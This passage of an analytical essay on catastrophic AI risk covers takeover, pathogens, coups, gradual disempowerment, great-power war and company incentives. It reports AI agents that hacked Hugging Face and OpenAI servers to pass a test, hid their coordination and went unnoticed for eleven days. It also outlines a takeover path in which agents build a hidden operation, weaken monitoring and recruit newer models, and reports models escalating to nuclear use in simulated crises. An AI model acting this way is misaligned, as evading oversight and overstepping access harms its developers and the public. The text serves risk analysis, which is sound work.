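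The incident makes Carlsmith's third premise more likely, since OpenAI had tried to train useful, well-behaved models and got some that would attack a stranger's computers to pass a test. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because the damage was tiny compared with $1 trillion. It provides almost no evidence about the fifth, because most of the attack's organisers stopped when their runs ended early on 12 July, so they had no control over the computers running them.

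Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out several months before the incident, in which agents showed at least weak versions of the first four abilities.

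In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company by early 2027. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company handed over more of its work to them. If governments and armies came to depend on the same systems, the agents might eventually be able to seize power by force. Compared with the cheating that models did six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover.

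That judgement is hard to test, and several steps in her chain could fail. A hidden operation needs computing power, which somebody pays for and may notice. Newer models may not cooperate with older ones, particularly if the company has trained them on the records of this incident. An army can also keep its weapons disconnected from these systems. But each of these safeguards depends on people suspecting something is wrong.

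Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries about a smaller and earlier disaster. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would come close to the damage threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, more than forty years before Carlsmith's deadline.

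### Engineered pathogens

A person who wants to cause a pandemic must obtain or make a dangerous pathogen, produce enough of it and release it, and the disease must then spread faster than doctors and governments can respond. AI might provide the expertise to do this. Very few of the people who know how to make a virus want to kill millions with it, so the danger would increase if AI gave the same ability to everyone who does want to, even if the pathogens were no worse.

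The best direct test of this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' biological safety filters off.

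Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but even this difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through the tasks before failing. When the researchers combined all the results, AI appeared to make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

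This is only partly reassuring. The researchers designed the trial expecting 40% of AI users and 19% of the others to finish. With only nine successes in total, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial largely rules out the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a moderate benefit.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and the participants never had to combine the steps into one project or hide their work. In other ways, the participants were worse off than a terrorist might be. They had only four hours of training in using AI, could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, and were presumably less determined.

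The trial's most important limitation was the models it used. For most of the trial, these were systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 answered more accurately. Better advice will help only a little if novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, but if they failed because the advice was wrong, the protection their failure provided is already disappearing.

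Each explanation has some support. The participants' preference for YouTube suggests that they needed to see how to do things, which written advice conveys badly. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial is therefore good evidence about 2025, but not a sound basis for estimating the danger from the models on sale in December 2026.

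Even a capable attacker could fail at the later steps. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, monitoring can detect an outbreak early, and vaccines, masks and isolation can slow it. These defences also work against natural pandemics and against attackers who don't use AI.

### Why extinction is harder than mass death

A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave 800,000 people alive. If it missed a tenth of the population, more than 800 million would survive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely on security, discusses how hard it would be for a disease to kill everyone in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough for humanity to recover.

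In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study led by Vermeer, three researchers tried to describe how AI could kill every human being. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively threaten extinction. They set aside whether AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

They concluded that some people would probably survive the launch of all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear weapons, or a faster version of ordinary climate change. They could not rule out extinction through pathogens or greenhouse gases. An attacker could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and AI could help spread them quickly around the world. Industry could also produce enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases to make the Earth uninhabitable. In both cases the attacker would have to overcome serious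 obstacles, such as reaching communities that had isolated themselves, or hiding a huge chemical industry from international monitors.

According to Vermeer, an AI system could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept working after human society had collapsed. The last condition separates extinction from mass death. A terrorist group that releases a pathogen is likely to die or fall apart along with the rest of society, leaving nobody to search for survivors on remote islands. A pathogen is therefore unlikely to cause extinction unless something that can operate without people kills the survivors.

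Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could cause extinction, and he thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four abilities, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He supports researching AI safety, improving pandemic monitoring and reducing the number of nuclear weapons, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened extinction.

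The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study should have started with how an AI could take control, not how it could kill everyone. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. For example, the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI system seeking control might need to kill only a similarly small share of humanity, and could then do anything with the survivors, with no time limit. The group also argues that a more intelligent system might find methods that RAND's three researchers did not think of.

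The Dutch example exaggerates how easy conquest is, since a large army had already invaded and other people died in the fighting, but the general point is still a good one. RAND's calculations show that killing everyone directly is difficult. This makes sudden extinction less likely but doesn't reduce the probability of losing control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

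### Seizure of power by a small group

People could also lose control to other people. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants today. If AI systems did those jobs, as in the slow takeover described earlier, dictators would no longer need these people's cooperation.

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson and two colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The leaders of an institution could openly replace its staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build in secret loyalties, so that a system used by an army works normally for years and then obeys one person at the decisive moment. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking. They think the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and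 the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are also vulnerable.

This route does not require a misaligned AI. A model that did exactly what its owner wanted would be ideal for a coup. Much of the research that blocks Carlsmith's route could therefore leave this one open, or even make it easier. Different measures would be needed to prevent it. An army could require its AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and let several independent teams inspect how developers trained them. A government could also ensure that no single company or ministry had sole access to the best models. These measures are hard to introduce once a coup has started, but none of them needs a scientific breakthrough.

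Competition between AI developers also helps protect against coups. While rivals are only a few months apart, anyone planning a coup with the best model must expect opponents to have one nearly as good. That protection would weaken if one developer used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead.

A coup in one country would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers also conquered or outlasted every other government and then stayed in power permanently. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, supporters turned against him, the public revolted or a foreign army won. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would make revolts and betrayals much less likely, and a system that kept following a dead ruler's instructions might solve the problem of succession. But AI would not remove foreign enemies unless the regime had a very large lead over them. A national coup is therefore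 much more likely than a permanent world dictatorship, and estimates of the first's probability should not be used for the second.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People have money mostly because companies need their work, and this spending power leads companies to make what people want.

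If AI does that work better and more cheaply, this connection weakens, even if no AI system plans it. A firm that requires human approval for every decision would lose business to one that does not. Students have less reason to spend ten years learning a profession that AI may soon take over, so fewer people can do the job and the change becomes harder to reverse. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less need to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content.

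Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps thanks to public payments, but gradually lose influence over an economy that is growing very fast. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the second outcome as a causal chain from capable AI to widespread use, then mass unemployment, and finally people who cannot meet their basic needs.

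Voters might break this chain by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Shareholders in those companies would also still have an income and want things made for humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies that gain most from replacing people will have the money to influence laws and public opinion, and will use it to protect their position. Shareholders might also have to hand over their decisions to AI, since those who did not would lose money to those who did.

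States that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Many of them have been able to ignore their citizens' wishes, which fits the argument. Norway has not, probably because it had a strong democracy before it found oil. This suggests that the result depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives, and that acting before AI replaces most work has some value. However, oil states still need human soldiers and police, so the comparison may understate the danger.

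*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection is fair, because hundreds of millions of unemployed people would probably strike, riot or vote for drastic restrictions on AI while they still could. These scenarios are most convincing when living standards keep rising and few people see any reason to object.

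Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. Making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because the owners are under pressure to compete. Kulveit and colleagues show that human influence has depended partly on human usefulness, but they are less convincing when they argue that people would fail to find another basis for that influence over several decades.

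### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will be powerful enough, soon enough, for most of these chains to work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new model may appear every few months, but hospitals, banks and armies take years to reorganise their work around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time to notice and correct problems.

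They also distinguish between how capable a system is and how much power people give it. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger humanity would first fail at many less important jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of anything vital. They would counter misuse mainly with defences outside the model, such as better computer security and protection against pandemics. They call this approach resilience and prefer it to keeping powerful models in a few hands, which could create the concentration of power that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

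The July incident is awkward for part of this argument. The agents took control of Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's research cluster without being given it, by exploiting security flaws, and their developer had tested its models extensively. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security measures would have prevented most of the incident, and that Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems simply by cutting off access.

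The deeper disagreement may be about how quickly AI is adopted. Slow adoption in places like hospitals offers little protection if the danger starts inside AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately. Amodei says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. If he is right, the argument from slow adoption still applies to gradual disempowerment, which requires the whole economy to change, but much less to a takeover that begins inside an AI company.

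In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with their opponents, the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI rapidly escaping human control. Both sides agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that if AI able to do nearly everything people can do arrived within a few years, it would not be a normal technology. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when such AI will arrive.

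### Scoring the routes

The scores below are rough judgements, and "catastrophic" has Grey and Segerie's narrower sense of a disaster that allows recovery.

| Outcome | Severity | Probability | Reversibility | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control | Existential | Moderate: over 10% by 2070 for Carlsmith | None once complete | Years of small failures, then perhaps only days |
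| A pathogen made with AI's help kills hundreds of millions | Catastrophic | Low to moderate, and rising as models improve | Societies can recover | Weeks after release |
| Such a pathogen kills everyone | Existential | Very low without an AI system to finish the job | None | Weeks after release |
| A small group takes permanent power worldwide | Existential | Low, though a national coup is much likelier | Very hard | Months, or none if loyalties are secret |
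| Gradual disempowerment | Existential at its worst | Unknown | Easy at first, then increasingly hard | Years or decades, but with no clear alarm |

The scores for pathogens have the most evidence. Past pandemics show how many people a disease can kill and that societies recover, and population arithmetic supports the low score for extinction. The probability of an attack is less certain. Hong and colleagues measured only one step in such an attack, using models now out of date. No trial can measure how many people would want to carry one out.

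For misaligned AI, the July incident is evidence about warning time. Small failures came first, yet after the agents rebuilt their message board, the developer still took eleven days to notice what they were doing. Estimates of the probability rest mainly on argument, because nobody has observed Carlsmith's fifth premise and the incident barely tests it. The claim that a completed takeover would be irreversible also rests on argument, but a strong one, since a system that could defeat everyone's resistance once could presumably do so again.

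Small groups have often seized power, and many people have suffered as a result, but there is no historical evidence that a regime can last forever. The existential score therefore depends entirely on the argument that AI would remove the usual causes of a regime's fall.

Every score for gradual disempowerment rests on argument rather than evidence, but evidence could arrive sooner than for the other routes. American workers' share of income has stayed near 60% through the spread of electricity, computers and the internet. If it fell to 40% within a decade while the economy boomed, we would have seen the first half of the chain happen, and what voters did next would be a good test of the second half.

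## War between great powers

A war between any two of the United States, China and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people, even if no AI system escaped control and no terrorist misused one. AI could make such a war more likely or more deadly. It might lead a government to believe that a rival will soon be unbeatable, expose nuclear weapons that used to be safe from attack, leave leaders less time to think, or give them bad advice. Going by Vermeer's RAND study, the main danger is mass death rather than extinction.

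### Fear of a rival's coming advantage

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

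Suppose two states dispute a region worth 100 points to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 points in the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 points to each, so both would prefer any division that gives them more than that. But new AI systems will soon raise one state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Fighting will then be worth 70 points to the rising state, which will accept nothing less, so the declining state can hope for 30 at most. The declining state attacks now because it can expect 40 points from doing so.

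Both states would be better off if the rising one gave its rival 45 points permanently. But once the rising state is stronger, it could get at least 70 points by fighting, so its rival has no reason to trust a promise of 45. The bargain fails because the shift in power (30 points) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war (20 points), however those losses are divided between them.

The example assumes that a war would settle the dispute permanently, that both sides agree on the odds and care only about the average outcome, and that nobody can enforce a promise. It also assumes that the declining state is certain of the shift. If the balance might not shift, that state could hope for up to 60 points by waiting, and attacking would make sense only if it were more than two-thirds sure of the shift.

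The example assumes that the shift comes before the region has brought its owner much benefit. If the years before the shift accounted for at least a seventh of the region's total value, the rising state could prevent war by giving up the whole region for those years. A slow rise is therefore less dangerous than a fast one.

AI could make a state's power rise unusually fast. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them. They add that an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, an example of the commitment problem. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves, as well as to deny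 them to a rival.

China's leaders show little sign of seeing things this way yet. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and don't foresee a moment of profound disadvantage. He accepts that this could change if a single decisive threshold became apparent.

Nuclear weapons also discourage war. Both sides could lose far more in a nuclear war than the 30 points at issue in the example, so a declining state would do better to give up the 30 points. This deterrence depends on each side's weapons being able to survive a surprise attack.

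### Threats to nuclear forces

Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that an attacker can never be sure of destroying them all. AI might find these weapons by combining huge amounts of data from satellites and underwater sensors. It might also improve missile defences enough to stop the few that survived an attack. If a government believed it could escape retaliation, war would seem much less dangerous, and it might fight over a shift in power that it would previously have tolerated.

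Fearon himself doubts that AI will provide either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an attacker could never realistically test an operation as complex as a disarming strike. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, other ways of delivering weapons, and command systems disconnected from outside networks.

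A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others, so it would be too reassuring if a single cyberattack could disable the whole command system. Even so, few leaders would risk losing several cities on an untested plan.

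However, a government could act dangerously even while it still has its deterrent. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so the fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could itself prompt an attack. A frightened government might also take smaller steps, such as preparing to launch its missiles on the first, unconfirmed warning of an attack. That would protect the missiles but make a false alarm far more dangerous.

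### Less time to decide

President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Automated weapons and cyberattacks could leave leaders only minutes to decide what to do. If one side's AI can disable an air defence network in ten minutes, the other side cannot wait for a meeting, so it allows its own system to respond at once. Each government may dislike this arrangement but think it safer than being slower than its rival. Even if the systems work as intended, they could turn a border incident into a war before anyone has time to negotiate.

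*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements are valuable, but a president with five minutes and a single machine-written assessment may control the decision only formally.

AI could also make crises safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that wars often begin because governments misread each other, and that advanced AI could help them predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. She acknowledges that AI could also magnify their mistakes if they treated its output as neutral truth.

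### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what advice today's models would give. Payne had three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without notifying the opponent.

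Every game included nuclear threats or alerts. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons on the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, but only certain scenarios had them, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

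The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one of the other cases and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. A model that never intends to start an all-out nuclear war can therefore still be dangerous if it regularly escalates so far that a single accident could cause it.

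Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found that models showed more restraint. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers produced 9,514 questions by varying which country the model was advising and how the scenario described the danger. They put each question to eight American and Chinese models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

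In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use more than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The country being advised mattered more than the wording. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies, so it is not necessarily a fault.

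The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A general who asked the same question twice might get very different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee caution.

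The two experiments differ partly because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would do so in about 27% of games, still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne observed. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of the games, which had an aggressive opponent, a history of broken promises and a winner.

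Neither experiment included human players or advisers for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have been more careful. An earlier study of a US–China crisis compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues gave the models only a fixed list of answers. When they let the models reject the list in a small sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time. The researchers' questions were all in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. All the models in both experiments were older than the best available in December 2026.

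These results are a good reason not to let such models make military decisions. They are weaker evidence about whether models would make war more likely as advisers, because that depends on how often leaders would follow their advice. No one can yet certify that a model would be a safe adviser, because according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use.

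### How likely is such a war?

Most published estimates concern nuclear war in general. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years, and Shulman and Thornley use his figure. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%. The two groups disagreed much less about this than about human extinction from AI.

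A war between great powers could also stay conventional, so it must be more likely than a nuclear war between them. The last large one was in Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other until 1953. After 73 years without such a war, Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for events that have not happened for a long time, gives a 12% chance of one in the next ten years and about 50% by 2100. The formula uses only the length of the peace. If nuclear weapons are the reason for that peace, the true figures are probably lower.

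None of these numbers isolates AI's contribution. Suppose AI raised the risk of a nuclear war that would kill 800 million people by a fifth, from 5% to 6%. The extra percentage point would mean 8 million expected deaths, a tenth as many as from a 1% risk of extinction but 40 times as many as from a 20% chance of losing 1 million people. The increase of a fifth is a guess, and AI might also lower the risk in some ways, such as by improving predictions of how a rival would react.

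### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that fears a rival's progress can sometimes stop it without a war. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the possibility of such sabotage as a source of stability.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals.

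In the earlier example, the declining state attacked because war was its only way to prevent the shift in power. If it could prevent the shift by damaging a data centre, losing 2 points instead of 20, it would not need a war. A rising state that expected the sabotage would have less reason to attempt the leap, and perhaps neither side would have to act.

Critics doubt that threats to sabotage a rival's AI project are credible. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also think the threat would deter little, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford doubts that either country can gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

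Countries would also struggle to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches for a threshold that nobody can define. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if data centres became secure against cyberattacks and other sabotage, countries could threaten them only with missiles.

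Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A government that expects a rival to gain total dominance will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, and agreed warnings and inspections would make a rash attack less likely. Their proposed threshold for a response is the point when a rival state's AI systems start designing their successors without human involvement. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from there, which would leave time to act. They think the threshold need not be exact, since vague American threats seem to have deterred cyberattacks on the power grid.

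The temptation already exists, which is a good reason for governments to discuss it. The proposed threshold, the end of human involvement in research, is less convincing. Developers are automating research gradually, with people checking less each month, so there may never be a day when human involvement clearly ends.

Mazarr prefers mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI projects, backed by good intelligence and by data centres that could survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. Mazarr sees strong protection for data centres as reassuring because it makes a first strike pointless, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

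How threatening protected data centres look to rivals depends largely on how quickly superintelligence arrives. If it arrives unevenly over many years, as Mazarr expects, rivals will have time to adjust and the data centres will look harmless. If it arrives within a year or two, the same protection may look like the last step before a takeover. The recent acceleration that Amodei describes makes Mazarr's assumption less reliable.

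### Why war gets little technical safety work

Jensen and colleagues found few earlier studies of how language models handle nuclear decisions, and political scientists have written most of the work on AI and war. One reason is that safety researchers usually look for a fault in a model and try to fix it, but no single model causes the danger of war. Company criteria leave war out partly because nobody can test a model for it. A rival government would fear a perfectly obedient superintelligence at least as much as an unreliable one, so better alignment alone would not calm it.

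Some technical work would still help. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where advanced chips are and to inspect data centres using AI. If these worked without exposing trade secrets, two governments could limit their AI projects and each check that the other was doing the same. That would address the commitment problem directly, since governments can trust a promise more if they can quickly detect when it is broken. Researchers could also test military systems for inconsistent advice, or protect the networks that carry nuclear orders.

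Another obstacle is that the governments that regulate AI companies also buy from them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

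Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon.

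Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

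The Pentagon can reasonably say that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces use lawful tools. But the dispute makes it riskier for any developer to restrict military use for safety reasons. A smaller company that sells mainly to the armed forces could not afford to refuse as Anthropic did, since the whole contract was worth only about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

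### Rivalry as a reason for speed

Competition between companies pushes developers to move quickly, and rivalry between states gives them a patriotic reason to do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This argument should be taken seriously because, if the United States stopped and China did not, power would still shift, but towards a government that its citizens cannot vote out. A country with a one-year lead can also spend six months on testing and still arrive first, which it could not do if its rival were level.

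Kreps gives a different argument for speed. She thinks the period before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else has, is the most dangerous, so shortening it would be safer. But she assumes that governments can observe each other's progress reasonably well, and she admits that some may prefer secrecy. Her chapter also put full AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level) 15 to 30 years away, and there is less to gain by hurrying if the wait is shorter than that.

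Chinese leaders can make the same case for speed, and an American lead that reassures Washington would frighten Beijing because it shifts the balance of power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, adds in the RAND collection that American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. If they race ahead, their rivals may end up with the results. A lead also gives the leader time for testing, but the leader may not use it that way.

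The argument therefore supports keeping a lead more than going as fast as possible. Amodei accepts this, since he favours a slowdown by American companies, continued limits on chip exports and coordination with China on safety.

### The US–China incident hotline

The United States and China have taken a first step towards that coordination. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out the dispute over chip exports. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described mistrust and accusations of AI theft as the main obstacles.

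Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council confirmed this the next day and said the next exchange would take place in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two leaders signed no formal AI agreement.

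The channel could be most useful after an accident. Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead. The Chinese government might have concluded that the American government was responsible, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But a call cannot solve the commitment problem, because nothing a president says today limits what a much stronger country will do in five years.

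Washington can warn Beijing about an accident only if it knows one has happened, and in July OpenAI itself found out late. Beijing would also have to believe that the attack was an accident, which a government that had ordered it would also claim.

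## Why companies underinvest in preventing catastrophes

Companies decide how carefully to build and test the models that could cause most AI disasters other than war, which is a decision for governments. Every developer has a commercial reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin it, but that reason is no stronger when the disaster would be even larger. Competition can also weaken it.

### The limit on what a company can lose

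An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who didn't make it. If a criminal uses a developer's model to shut down a city's power grid, most of the cost falls on residents who may never have used the model. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harm, because the harm costs them less than it costs everyone else. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the company, but only up to what the company owns.

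Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $20 billion would lower its probability from 1.5% to 1%. The safeguard reduces society's expected loss by 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion, so it is worth buying. But a firm worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard reduces the firm's expected loss by at most $5 billion. A firm that cares only about profit will not spend $20 billion on it.

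The two decisions follow different rules:

society buys if: cost < r × H

the firm buys if: cost < r × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

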